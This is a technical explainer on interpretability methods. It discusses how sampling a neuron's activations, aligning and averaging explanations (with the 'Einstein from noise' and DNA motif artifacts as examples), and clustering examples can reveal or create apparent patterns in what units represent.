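The image counts in the first two rows are those that two popular methods use to describe a neuron. These images matter more than others, but they are too few to account for much of what the channel does. Impact was more concentrated in later layers. The top 10% of images held 12% of the impact in the first layer and 39% in the last group of layers.

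The measure probably overstates the role of weak activations somewhat. It adds absolute values, so small, random changes in the loss accumulate over tens of thousands of images instead of cancelling. It also counts a change the same whether the channel helps or hurts on that image.

Weaker activations may also have a different meaning. One channel in ResNet-50 fires most strongly on snowmobiles, skis and sleds, but many of the images with lower activations show dogs. Methods that used only the top images missed the dogs. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a channel as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to all its activations. In the last group of layers, activations predicted from these descriptions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real ones, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. Most of the variation in activations remained unexplained.

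Earlier methods had looked only at the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) used a clustering algorithm to sort all the nonzero activations of a neuron in ResNet-18 into five bands, from weakest to strongest. For each band, they searched for the combination of up to three labelled concepts, such as "street AND NOT car", that best matched the image regions where the neuron's activation fell in that band.

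They then tested whether the network uses each band by setting the activations in it to zero and counting how often the prediction changed.

| Activations set to zero | Predictions changed | Bands with only a generic label |
|---|---|---|
| Band 1 (weakest) | 9.7% | 93% |
| Band 2 | 12.9% | 37% |
| Band 3 | 12.3% | 1% |
| Band 4 | 11.6% | 0% |
| Band 5 (strongest) | 13.8% | 0% |
| Top 0.5% only | 12.9% | – |

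La Rosa and colleagues conclude that the whole range of activations influences the network's decisions. But their test does not correct for the bands' unequal sizes. Removing the top 0.5% of activations changed nearly as many predictions as removing the entire top band, so the strongest activations may have had by far the largest effect per activation.

The last column of the table comes from a control. In the weakest band, the best label was nearly always generic, such as "black OR blue OR grey". The method produced the same kind of label in all bands of an untrained network, which has learned no concepts. So the weakest activations affected predictions even though the method could not connect them with any specific concept.

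In the middle and upper bands, La Rosa and colleagues found that some neurons became more specific as their activation rose, such as one that responded to streets in increasingly particular settings. Others responded to unrelated concepts in different bands, such as one with bands for windmills, closets and amusement parks. From a manual check of 128 neurons, the researchers estimate that about 85% respond to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. An earlier study that looked only at the highest activations had found 31%.

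Part of this increase comes from examining more bands. If each of five bands independently had a 31% chance of revealing an unrelated concept, about 84% of neurons would show one in at least one band. The figure could therefore be higher even if the lower bands were no messier than the top one. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that deciding which concepts count as unrelated is subjective.

### Sampling from the whole range

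A simple remedy is to show examples from several levels of activation. In quantile sampling, researchers sort all the inputs that activate a unit, divide them into groups of equal size, and pick a few at random from each. *DECODE* (2026), for example, uses four groups and takes five examples from each.

The table shows this and some alternatives applied to the two-concept unit. The equal-width bands cover activations of 0–7, 7–14, 14–21 and above 21.

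| How the examples are chosen | Expected A | Expected B |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Five from each quarter of the tokens that activate the unit | 2 | 18 |
| Five from each of four bands of equal width | 15 | 5 |
| 20 tokens drawn with probability proportional to activation | 5 | 15 |
| Top 10, plus five from each quarter | 12 | 18 |

Quantile sampling reveals B but makes A easy to overlook. About one in seven pages sampled this way would contain no A, even though A causes all of the strongest activations. If a concept makes up a share p of the tokens that activate a unit, a random sample needs roughly 3/p examples to have a 95% chance of including it. For a share of 1%, that is about 300 examples.

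Bands of equal width include both concepts, but most of the examples come from a small minority of tokens. Only about nine tokens in the whole sample have values above 21, and they get as many places on the page as the 109,000 below 7. None of these pages shows how common each concept is unless it also lists how many tokens each group represents.

Delisle and Tan used the combination in the last row. They gave a language model up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations, and asked it to describe the latent. This covers both ends of the range but makes the prompt longer for every latent. In *FADE* (2025), more examples led to better descriptions but raised the cost.

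Mixed examples are also harder to interpret. Oikarinen and Weng cite a 2023 study in which people could often make sense of a unit's highest activations but struggled as more of the range was included. Some weak examples may have no common theme, as with the generic labels in La Rosa and colleagues' weakest band.

Dividing the range at fixed percentiles can split the activations for one concept between two groups, which is why La Rosa and colleagues chose clustering instead. Each group then matches the concept less well, so the method may miss the concept, or give both groups the same label and crowd out another concept. More groups do not necessarily help. When La Rosa and colleagues used 10 or 15 clusters instead of 5, fewer than about 30% of the labels were new.

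Quantile sampling also doesn't correct for the choice of text. Applying it to neuron 221 using only Quora questions would better describe how the neuron behaves on Quora questions, but it wouldn't show how the neuron behaves on novels.

Despite these options, many researchers still rely on top examples. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) ranks a latent's examples by their highest activation and keeps up to 12. In each example, it marks only tokens whose activation is at least 60% of the highest in that example. A weaker response to a second concept would go unmarked, even in the same sentence.

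### The case for top examples

A page of top examples may still be the right summary if the rest of the network mostly ignores weak activations. In the two-concept example, B accounts for 77% of the unit's effect if later layers respond in proportion to its activation. But suppose a later unit responds only to the amount by which the activation exceeds a threshold c. The total amount above the threshold is then

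30,000 × e^(−c/3) for A and 100,000 × e^(−c) for B.

| Threshold c | A's share of the effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 23% |
| 1.8 | 50% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 7 | 97% |

With a threshold of 7, a page showing only A would describe nearly all of the unit's effect on the output. Superposition is a reason to expect such thresholds. If concepts have overlapping directions, each concept weakly activates units that mainly represent other concepts, and the network can reduce this interference by ignoring small values.

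There is some evidence that strong activations indicate the expected concept more reliably than weak ones. The commentary *i am the golden gate bridge* reports that, for a few latents Anthropic's researchers selected for close study, the expected concept was almost always present when the activation was strong and often present when it was weak. Many of the failures involved related concepts. Because these latents were hand-picked, a typical one may be less reliable.

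Top examples have also proved useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons using their top passages, automated descriptions and the words they promote. The selected neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than a search by keyword or similarity, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But a detector only has to fire on the right texts, so a neuron can work well as one even if it has other functions that nobody has noticed.

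Results on weak activations in language models do not settle whether 20 examples are enough. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model predicts text almost as well with only the strongest 7.8% of its neuron activations on each token. But 7.8% is far more than a page can show, and the strongest 7.8% of tokens for the two-concept unit are 89% B. The test also ranked neurons against each other on the same token, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), so an activation can be among the strongest on its token and still be far too weak for the neuron's own list of top examples.

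Researchers can test the defence for any one unit by setting its activation to zero wherever it is below that of the weakest example on the page, then measuring how much the model's predictions change. If they barely change, the page covers the range of activations that matters on the dataset tested. A large change would mean that the page also needs examples with weaker activations.

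## Can lining explanations up create a pattern that is not there?

Alignment alters the explanations, because researchers move each one before averaging, whereas a page of top examples only leaves inputs out. If researchers choose each move by looking at the explanation itself, the average can contain a pattern that is absent from the data.

Lining traces up by their largest values can create a pattern from pure noise. If many traces each contain 100 values drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, their average tends to 0 at every position. If each trace is first shifted so that its largest value sits in the centre, with values that run off one end re-entering at the other, the centre of the average tends to about 2.51, the expected maximum of 100 such values. Every other position tends to about −0.025, because shifting a trace doesn't change its total and the totals have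 a mean of 0, so the other 99 positions have to offset the centre.

More data make the false peak look more convincing. With 10,000 traces, the random error at any position is at most about 0.01, and the peak is about 250 times as large. The peak would be overwhelmingly significant on a standard test, because such tests don't account for the central value having been picked for being large.

A real signal may not help. Suppose each trace also has a bump, a fixed height added to one value at a random position.

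| Height of the bump | Centre of the aligned average | Traces with the bump in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure noise) | 2.51 | – |
| 1 | 2.54 | 8% |
| 5 | 5.00 | 99% |

A bump of height 1 barely changes the average, and 92% of the traces have noise in the centre. A bump of height 5 nearly always determines the shift, so the average shows its height correctly. Alignment is therefore most misleading when single explanations are too noisy to show a pattern, which is also when researchers most need to average.

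### Einstein from Noise

Biologists met this problem in cryo-electron microscopy, which takes pictures of frozen molecules. The electron beam damages the molecules, so exposures have to be weak and the pictures are extremely noisy. Researchers often line up many pictures with a template, an initial guess at what the molecule looks like, and average them. In a well-known demonstration, the template is a portrait of Einstein and the pictures contain only noise. The procedure has three steps:

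1. Match: compare a noise picture with the portrait at every possible shift, by multiplying overlapping pixels and adding up the products.
2. Shift: move the picture to the position with the highest total.
3. Average: repeat this for every picture and take the mean.

The result looks like Einstein. *Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2026) describes how the effect became central to a dispute over whether the pictures behind a structure of an HIV molecule, published in 2013, contained any molecules or only noise.

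A short argument explains the resemblance. Call the total from the first step the match. The match between the final average and the portrait equals the mean of the best matches of the single pictures. At any fixed shift, a noise picture's match has a mean of 0, but the best of several matches does not. For two matches a and b,

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2.

The first term has a mean of 0, and the second has a positive mean unless a and b are always equal. Allowing more shifts can only raise the maximum. The average therefore correlates positively with the portrait for any zero-mean noise, apart from degenerate cases.

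Any picture is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). The phases largely determine where edges and outlines appear. Balanov and colleagues prove in their main theorem that as the number of noise pictures M grows, every phase of the average converges to the portrait's phase, with a mean squared error proportional to 1/M. The magnitudes converge to positive values that need not be proportional to the portrait's. The average therefore has Einstein's outlines but is not an exact copy.

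The theorem assumes that the noise is independent and normally distributed with the same variance in every pixel, that shifts wrap around the edges, and that the portrait contains every frequency except possibly the zero frequency, which is its average brightness. The proof covers one-dimensional signals, and Balanov and colleagues explain how to extend it to pictures.

For very large pictures, the error in the phase at frequency k approaches

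1 / (4M × |Xₖ|² × ln d),

where d is the number of pixels and |Xₖ| is the template's magnitude at that frequency, after scaling the template so that its squared values add up to 1. The strongest waves in the template therefore appear first. The average also becomes a scaled copy of the template, provided that no single frequency dominates the template and that it does not resemble shifted copies of itself. The scale is the standard deviation of the noise times √(2 ln d).

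Centring each trace on its maximum is the same procedure with a single spike as the template. For 100 values, the formula gives a scale of 3.03, but the false peak rises 2.53 above the other positions, so the limiting formula is only a rough guide at this size.

With other kinds of noise, the average still correlates with the template, but its phases may not converge. In simulations with uniform or Poisson noise, the phase error stopped shrinking for signals of 8 values but fell as predicted for signals of 1,024. Normal noise that is correlated between pixels satisfies the theorem if the correlation depends only on the distance between them, measured with the edges wrapped around. Without that wrapping, the error again levelled off for short signals and kept falling for long ones.

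### Rotations, weak signals and repeated alignment

Aligning by rotation or reflection, rather than by shifts, can also produce this effect. In *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, Yin and Ling (2026) studied a procedure that rotates or reflects clouds of points to match a template and then averages them. If the clouds are pure, normally distributed noise, the mean has the same singular vectors as the template, so it is the template stretched by different amounts along its own principal axes. If the template extends equally along all of these axes, the mean is an exact scaled copy.

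One test used a template of 4,000 points in the shape of Mickey Mouse's head. The head became visible after averaging about 10,000 clouds of noise, even when each cloud had lost one of its three dimensions. The number of clouds needed for a given resemblance grew in proportion to the number of points.

Their result for weak signals matches what happened with the bump of height 1. If the clouds contain a real signal of strength η, the mean usually differs from its pure-noise value only in proportion to η², so making a weak signal ten times weaker reduces its influence on the mean a hundredfold. The exception is when the template has fewer independent directions than the observations have dimensions. Yin and Ling point out that their model is simpler than real cryo-electron microscopy, partly because it assumes researchers already know which points correspond.

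Repeating the alignment with each average as the next template does not remove the bias either. *Expectation-Maximization for Low-SNR Multi-Reference Alignment* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2026) analyses a gentler procedure that weights every shift by how well it matches instead of choosing one. With unlimited noise data, the first template's phases stayed the same in every round, and its magnitudes shrank slowly, roughly as 1/√T after T rounds. The phases did drift when data was limited.

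### Where interpretability aligns explanations

Some common descriptions of units already involve an alignment. The units in the first layer of a DNA network are usually filters that each scan the sequence for a short pattern. To describe a filter, researchers often average the stretches of DNA that activate it strongly, so the filter determines where each stretch begins. Even random DNA would produce an average that resembles the filter's preferred pattern. The average fairly describes what activates the filter, but it doesn't show that the pattern is common in real genomes or that the network relies on it.

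TF-MoDISco, a tool for finding DNA motifs, aligns attributions instead. It first adds up the letters' scores in a sliding window, then decides which windows to keep by comparing their totals with a null distribution, the totals expected when there is nothing to find. Users can create this distribution by scoring shuffled sequences that preserve the frequency of each pair of adjacent letters. Otherwise, the tool fits a simple curve to the weaker scores and uses that curve as the null distribution.

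The default settings can override the threshold set by the null. In the version Shrikumar and colleagues describe, they lower the threshold if fewer than 3% of windows pass and raise it if more than 20% do. So 3% of windows would still go on to the next step even if the network had no pattern to be found.

The tool cuts out a segment around each of the highest windows and compares the segments in pairs. For two segments with scores xᵢ and yᵢ, the similarity is

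Σ sᵢ × min(|xᵢ|, |yᵢ|) / Σ max(|xᵢ|, |yᵢ|),

where sᵢ is 1 if the two scores have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. Shrikumar and colleagues preferred this to correlation because a single large score can dominate a correlation. Their example is the segment (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1). It has a correlation of 0.98 with a segment that shares only the 4 and is zero elsewhere, but 0.87 with one that matches everywhere except at the 4. The new measure reverses the order, giving 4/11 and 7/11.

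TF-MoDISco computes this similarity for every alignment in which the segments overlap by at least 70%, on both DNA strands, and keeps the highest value. For 40-letter segments, that means 50 alignments, so unrelated segments have 50 chances to look alike. The tool then clusters the segments, which needs its own null.

Within each cluster, the segment with the largest total score starts the motif. The tool adds the other segments from strongest to weakest, placing each where it best matches the average so far. The first segment is therefore the initial template for the alignment, as Einstein's portrait was.

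The tool uses the shuffled sequences only in the first step, to test whether a segment's score is unusually high. This does not show how strong a motif the same clustering and alignment would produce from shuffled sequences. A later check splits each motif into two groups and separates them if their averages have a correlation below 0.8. This can detect two real patterns that the tool merged by mistake, but a false pattern could pass because the tool had already aligned both groups to the same average.

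TF-MoDISco is better protected against false patterns than the Einstein procedure, which uses every picture. It discards weak windows, segments whose similarities look like noise, and motifs with fewer than 30 segments. *The periphery of nuclear speckles defines a spatially and temporally regulated compartment* (2026) used a newer version of TF-MoDISco and required at least 20 segments per motif and a false discovery rate of 0.05. If each remaining segment shows the motif clearly, the motif determines the alignment, as the bump of height 5 did.

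Single attribution maps are not always clear. *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) shows maps for five sequences from three attribution methods. Even the motif's location is hard to tell from the maps, and the methods sometimes disagree on whether the motif raises or lowers the output.

### Random DNA produces motifs too

No published study appears to have run shuffled sequences or an untrained network through all of TF-MoDISco's steps and counted the resulting motifs. The cryo-microscopy result therefore applies to aligned attributions only by analogy. The closest direct evidence is about older tools that search for motifs in raw DNA sequences without a neural network.

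The Einstein procedure has a simple equivalent in DNA. Suppose we take random sequences of 500 letters, choose any ten-letter word as the template, and pick the window in each sequence that matches it best. The best of the 491 windows matches about seven of the ten letters, so the average of the aligned windows shows each letter of the word about 70% of the time, instead of the 25% expected by chance. Biologists measure the strength of a motif in bits, and a motif of ten positions that never vary has 20 bits. This false motif has about 6.5 bits, however many sequences we use.

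A motif finder can do better because it chooses the template as well. Zia and Moses (2012), in *Towards a theoretical understanding of false positives in DNA motif finding*, considered an ideal tool that takes one window from each of n random sequences and looks for the strongest possible motif. They showed that the strength expected by chance is at most

log₂ L + 3W × log₂(n + 1) / n bits,

where L is the length of each sequence and W is the width of the motif. The table uses L = 500 and W = 10.

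| Number of sequences | Upper limit on a chance motif's strength |
|---|---|
| 10 | 19.3 bits |
| 30 | 13.9 bits |
| 100 | 11.0 bits |
| 1,000 | 9.3 bits |
| Unlimited | 9.0 bits |

Adding sequences lowers the limit at first, but it approaches log₂ L rather than zero. The ten-letter word shows that false motifs of at least 6.5 bits remain possible at any sample size. Zia and Moses ran four popular motif finders on random sequences, and all four returned false motifs. These were generally somewhat weaker than the limit, but their strengths varied with dataset size much as the formula predicts.

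*Discovering Motifs in Ranked Lists of DNA Sequences* (2007) cites an earlier study in which six motif finders returned high-scoring motifs from randomly chosen stretches of the genome between genes. This is weaker evidence of false motifs, because real DNA contains repeated patterns that the tools may have correctly detected. An attribution pipeline discards low-scoring windows, so it has fewer to choose from than a motif finder and may produce fewer false motifs of this kind.

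### Comparing ARGMINN's motifs with pooled ones

Tseng and colleagues designed a network called ARGMINN to make this kind of pipeline unnecessary. A penalty during training discourages two filters from responding to the same stretch of DNA, so that each filter learns one distinct motif. The researchers compared its motifs with those that TF-MoDISco extracted from a standard network's attributions.

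Six simulated datasets contained known motifs inserted into random backgrounds, after backgrounds that already contained a motif by chance had been removed. TF-MoDISco found every inserted motif but also reported 43 patterns that matched none of them, while ARGMINN reported no such patterns. In one dataset with a single motif, TF-MoDISco returned 17 versions of it. ARGMINN's motifs were closer to the true ones in 8 of 11 cases. On five real datasets, TF-MoDISco reported 99 patterns that matched no relevant motif, and ARGMINN reported 9.

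Part of the difference comes from the design of the comparison. ARGMINN had 8 filters on each simulated dataset, so it could report at most 8 motifs, while TF-MoDISco had no such limit. The two methods also explained different networks. The 43 extra patterns could be fragments of real motifs, quirks that the standard network had learned, noise in the attributions, or products of the clustering or alignment. Running TF-MoDISco on ARGMINN's attributions would have helped separate the effect of the network from that of the pipeline.

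ARGMINN's motifs are also averages of aligned segments. For each filter, Tseng and colleagues average every stretch of test DNA that activates it to at least half its maximum. Training has already fixed each filter as a template, so the method needs no separate clustering step and doesn't match segments to an average that changes as segments are added.

### Images that already line up

Some images need no fitted alignment because the same position always shows roughly the same part of the object. Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu (2021), in *Global explainability in aligned image modalities*, used wide-angle photographs of the retina. They flipped all the images of right eyes horizontally, trained a network to detect three diseases, and averaged its attribution heatmaps pixel by pixel. Whether they flipped an image depended on which eye it showed, not on its heatmap, so flipping cannot create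 a peak the way centring the traces did. The same applies to face photographs if researchers crop them to put the eyes at fixed points without using the heatmaps.

The averages mostly agreed with medical knowledge. For glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, the heatmap was strongest around the point where the nerve leaves the eye. But for retinal detachment, the bottom right corner appeared important, although it does not show the retina.

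Engelmann and colleagues first tested the averaged heatmap by erasing image regions from least to most important. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. Erasing half of the image barely reduced the AUC, and for glaucoma the most important 5% of the image was enough for an AUC above 0.8. They then started from a blank image and restored the least important regions first. The first 5% gave AUCs of 0.6 to 0.7, even though these regions lie outside the retina. The images may therefore contain a clue to the diagnosis that is unrelated to the eye, which the first test alone would not have revealed.

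An average can mislead even when positions are fixed. When Engelmann and colleagues averaged the photographs without flipping the right eyes, the result showed two optic discs, although each eye has only one. An averaged heatmap also hides how much the individual heatmaps differ, so Engelmann and colleagues suggest also plotting the variance at each pixel.

### Checks for alignment artifacts

Finding a motif again in new data does not show that it is real if researchers align the new data in the same way. If they centre new noise traces on their maxima, the peak of 2.51 will reappear. The shifts must come from information that is independent of what the researchers average. If they measured each trace twice, they could choose the shifts from the first measurement and average the second. Noise would then average to 0, and a real bump would remain wherever the first measurement had located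 it. With attributions, they could choose the shifts from one network's scores and average the scores of another network trained on different data. This would work only to the extent that the two networks' errors are independent.

Another check is to send shuffled sequences through the entire pipeline, including clustering and alignment, and keep only motifs that are stronger than those it returns. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, show why the comparison matters even when researchers already know the true motif. They measured how much of a motif overlaps with the highest-scoring stretch of the same length. For a motif of length L in a sequence of length N, the overlap expected by chance is

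L / (N − L + 1),

which is 3.8% for a motif of 19 letters in a sequence of 512. But researchers usually cut sequences so that the binding site is near the middle, which raises the figure to 7.0% for that motif. The table compares observed overlap with chance for five proteins that bind to DNA, taking account of where their motifs usually lie.

| Protein | Observed overlap | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|
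| CTCF | 58.6% | 7.0% |
| GATA1 | 50.2% | 4.4% |
| MAX | 33.9% | 3.6% |
| TBP | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| SP1 | 0.9% | 4.8% |

For TBP and SP1, the attributions were no better than chance, although the networks classified sequences accurately. The networks probably did not need the motifs. The TBP network gave random DNA an average score of 0.98, compared with 0.75 for sequences that TBP binds. A method that returned a clean TBP motif from this network would have found a pattern in the DNA that the network barely uses.

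The most direct check is to change the sequence and run the network again. Tseng and colleagues inserted combinations of ARGMINN's motifs into inactive DNA, and ARGMINN predicted about as much activity as it did for naturally active sequences. Borzoi, a separately trained network, gave similar results. Because Tseng and colleagues tested combinations, the results don't show that every motif matters. *Multiple instance fine-mapping* (2026) describes a more targeted test, which swaps letters between TF-MoDISco patterns with positive and negative effects and recomputes the predictions.

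Insertion does not replace the other checks. TF-MoDISco selects segments for their high scores, so a motif that closely copies one strong segment might raise the output even if the motif never recurs. The result also depends on the background sequence. The TBP network's output for random DNA is already close to its maximum, so inserting a motif could hardly raise it.

Deleting a motif has a similar problem. Han and Kim found that the CTCF network gave a completely blank sequence a score of 0.60, above the threshold for predicting that the protein binds. They therefore also replaced motifs with other letters in similar proportions and compared the effect with that of replacing an unrelated stretch of the same length.

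## How can a unit's examples be separated into distinct meanings?

Aligning and averaging explanations work best when the explanations share one pattern. A polysemantic unit has several patterns, and a single written label cannot easily describe them all.

The two-concept unit described earlier fires for concept A on 1% of tokens, with a mean activation of 3, and for concept B on 10% of tokens, with a mean of 1. Automated systems typically show a language model some of a unit's examples and ask for one description. If they show the 20 strongest examples, the label will name A. If they sample at random from all the tokens that activate the unit, about 91% of the examples will be B, and the label will probably name B. If both concepts are well represented, the model has to find something they have in common, which may be a category too broad to be informative. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues,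 2026) attributes such vague generalisations to the demand for a single description.

The table shows how well several labels would predict this unit's activation.

| Label | Share of all tokens it covers | Correlation with activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.48 |
| B | 10% | 0.48 |
| A broad category that includes both | 30% | 0.33 |
| "A or B" | 11% | 0.61 |
| A and B, each with its own mean activation | 11% | 0.69 |

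A and B score equally well because A's strength makes up for its rarity, so this score gives no reason to prefer either. The broad category scores worst because it covers many tokens on which the unit does not fire. But if a model is given only texts on which the unit fires, nothing in its input shows that its label is too broad.

### PRISM sorts the text before labelling it

An obvious remedy is to sort the examples into groups first and describe each group separately. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does this in four steps:

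1. Sample: average the unit's activation over each 512-token excerpt in a large collection of web text. Then divide the top 1% of excerpts into 1,000 narrow percentile bands and take one excerpt from each.
2. Embed: use a separate language model to turn each excerpt into a list of numbers, so that excerpts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Cluster: sort the lists into five groups with k-means, an algorithm that looks for k centres and assigns each point to the nearest one.
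4. Label: show a language model the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation in each group, with the most active tokens in brackets, and ask for a short description.

Unlike quantile sampling, the first step leaves out the lower 99% of excerpts, but 1,000 excerpts still cover far more than a page of 20. The second step may group excerpts by topic even if the neuron responds to a single word, because the embedding describes the whole excerpt.

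PRISM measures polysemanticity by how similar the five descriptions are to each other. An earlier project had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic (having only one meaning), but PRISM's descriptions of it included numbers and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

To test a description, the researchers had a language model write ten texts that fit it. They measured how reliably the unit's average activation was higher on these texts than on random ones. The score is an AUC, so 0.5 is chance level. They tested about 60 units in each model.

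| Units | Best of five descriptions | Average of the five | Earlier method with one description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| SAE latents in GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SAE latents in Gemma 2 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Comparing the best of PRISM's five descriptions with the earlier method's single description favours PRISM, because it gets five attempts. When the researchers replaced the descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons with ones written for other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as the earlier method's real descriptions. PRISM's 0.85 is well above that, so at least one of its five descriptions usually fits, although a typical one is no better than the earlier method's.

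Five different descriptions are also weak evidence of five meanings. The descriptions of Llama's neurons were often nearly as dissimilar as descriptions picked at random, which would make these neurons extremely polysemantic if the descriptions were accurate. But their average AUC was only 0.52, so many of them may be wrong.

NeuronScope clusters pieces of an explanation instead of the examples. A language model first writes one broad description that keeps every plausible cue. A second step breaks it into separate conditions, and a third groups similar conditions. The system then rewrites each group's description several times, using the description's correlation with the neuron's real activations as feedback. The method found 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in the tested layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting raised the correlations by about 0.05 to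 0.10 but could not add a concept that the first description had missed.

Before clustering images, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) crops each one to the region where the neuron fires most strongly. This reduces the influence of unrelated objects elsewhere in the image.

### Sorting examples by what caused the activation

We can also compare two examples by how the network computed the unit's activation for each. Suppose a unit computes 2p + 3q + r, where p detects fur, q detects parallel lines and r detects strong contrast.

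| Picture | p, q, r | Contributions of p, q, r | Unit's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3, 0, 1 | 6, 0, 1 | 7 |
| Maze | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 6, 1 | 7 |

The activation is the same for both pictures, but nearly all of it comes from fur in one and from lines in the other.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, applied this idea to three image classifiers, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. For each neuron in the second-to-last layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most. For each image, they scored how much each unit one layer earlier contributed to the neuron's activation, by multiplying that unit's activation by the gradient. They then used k-means to sort the images into two groups by these scores. The images for one ResNet-50 neuron split into lipstick and boars, and those for another into printed letters and orcas. The interpretability company Goodfire also clusters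 the subcircuits behind a neuron into modes.

To evaluate the groups, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron. They used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to measure how similar the crops were. PURE separated the crops better than a method that clusters the activations of the neuron's whole layer, and nearly as well as clustering the crops with a strong vision model. Whole-layer activations reflect everything in a picture. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, these activations also varied with whether the picture showed aeroplanes or boats, which were irrelevant to the neuron.

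PURE sorts a neuron's examples but leaves the neuron as it is. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) replaces the neuron with several subunits. It clusters upstream contributions with HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups without a preset number of clusters and so can also leave a neuron whole. It then divides the neuron's incoming weights among the subunits. If an upstream signal matters clearly more to some clusters than to the others, only those clusters' subunits receive its weight. Otherwise all the subunits share it equally.

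In the example, the dog subunit would compute 2p + r/2 and the maze subunit 3q + r/2. The dog picture gives them activations of 6.5 and 0.5, and the maze picture gives 0.5 and 6.5. The two activations add up to 7 for each picture, so the rest of the network receives the same number as before and its predictions do not change.

Bağcı and colleagues tested this mainly on the final layer of DINOv2, a vision model, with about eight subunits for every original neuron. The table gives two of their measures, both multiplied by 100. Coherence is the average similarity among the pictures that activate a unit most strongly. Predictability is the correlation, over all test images, between a unit's activation and a prediction based on a single concept.

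| Units | Coherence | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Neurons with weights split at random | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| Best SAE on each measure | 56.9 | 33.0 |
| Directions found by clustering the layer's activations | 80.1 | 25.7 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 |

Any division of the weights preserves the model's predictions, even a random one, so DUNE's subunits left its image classification accuracy unchanged at 84.3%, while SAEs lowered it by up to about seven points. Random splitting barely improved either measure, which is better evidence than the unchanged accuracy that DUNE's subunits are meaningful.

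The coherence scores favour methods that cluster in the layer's own activation space, because Bağcı and colleagues measure similarity in that space. The clustered directions have by far the highest coherence but are less predictable than DUNE's subunits.

The results for language models were mixed. On one layer of Gemma 3 270M, DUNE did best at predicting how strongly units fire, but some SAEs did better on three other tests. Bağcı and colleagues examined three neurons in that layer, which split into 24, 19 and 24 subunits. It is hard to say whether so many subunits correspond to distinct meanings.

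### One group can look like two

K-means returns as many groups as researchers ask for, whether or not the data contain any. Suppose a unit fires for dogs of all sizes, and the sizes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. There is only one group. If we split it at the mean, the upper half has a mean of √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the lower half has a mean of −0.80. Replacing every value with the mean of its half leaves a variance of

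(√(2/π))² = 2/π ≈ 0.64.

The split therefore "explains" 64% of the variance, and a language model could sensibly label the halves "small dogs" and "large dogs". Using more groups makes the result look even better.

| Data | Groups requested | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| One normal distribution | 2 | 64% |
| One normal distribution | 3 | 81% |
| One normal distribution | 5 | 92% |
| Two equal groups, centres 2 standard deviations apart | 2 | 68% |
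| Two equal groups, centres 4 standard deviations apart | 2 | 81% |

Two real groups whose centres are two standard deviations apart score only slightly higher than a single group. No fixed threshold would solve this, because the share of variance explained also depends on the number of dimensions. If the data vary equally and independently in d dimensions, splitting a single normal distribution in two explains only 64%/d of the variance.

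The same caution applies to PURE. In ResNet-50, clustering made the crops within each group more alike for most neurons, but this would happen even for a neuron with one meaning. The improvement was larger for a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons, which are better candidates for having several meanings. HDBSCAN has less of this problem than k-means because it doesn't have to split the data, but its results depend on settings such as the minimum group size.

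### Testing the split against chance

What researchers need is a null model, which shows how well the same procedure would separate examples that have no distinct groups. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, built a score around this idea. They take the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most strongly, embed them with CLIP, and use k-means to sort them into two to five groups. Three numbers describe the result:

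- S, how much closer patches are to their own group than to the nearest other group.
- Q, how closely the groups match the dataset's class labels.
- D, how much better each group's best text description fits than its second-best, out of 1,602 candidate phrases.

Each number is compared with its mean μ and standard deviation σ over 20 null cases. For S, the calibrated score is

Ŝ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = (S − μ)/σ,

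and likewise for Q and D. A result at chance level gives 0.5. The index is the product Ŝ × Q̂ × D̂, so a neuron at chance on all three scores 0.125, and a high index requires all three to be high.

The null case for Q shuffles the group labels, which removes any link between groups and classes. But a neuron with one meaning could still pass this test. For example, if a dog neuron's patches split into small and large dogs, the groups would match different breed labels.

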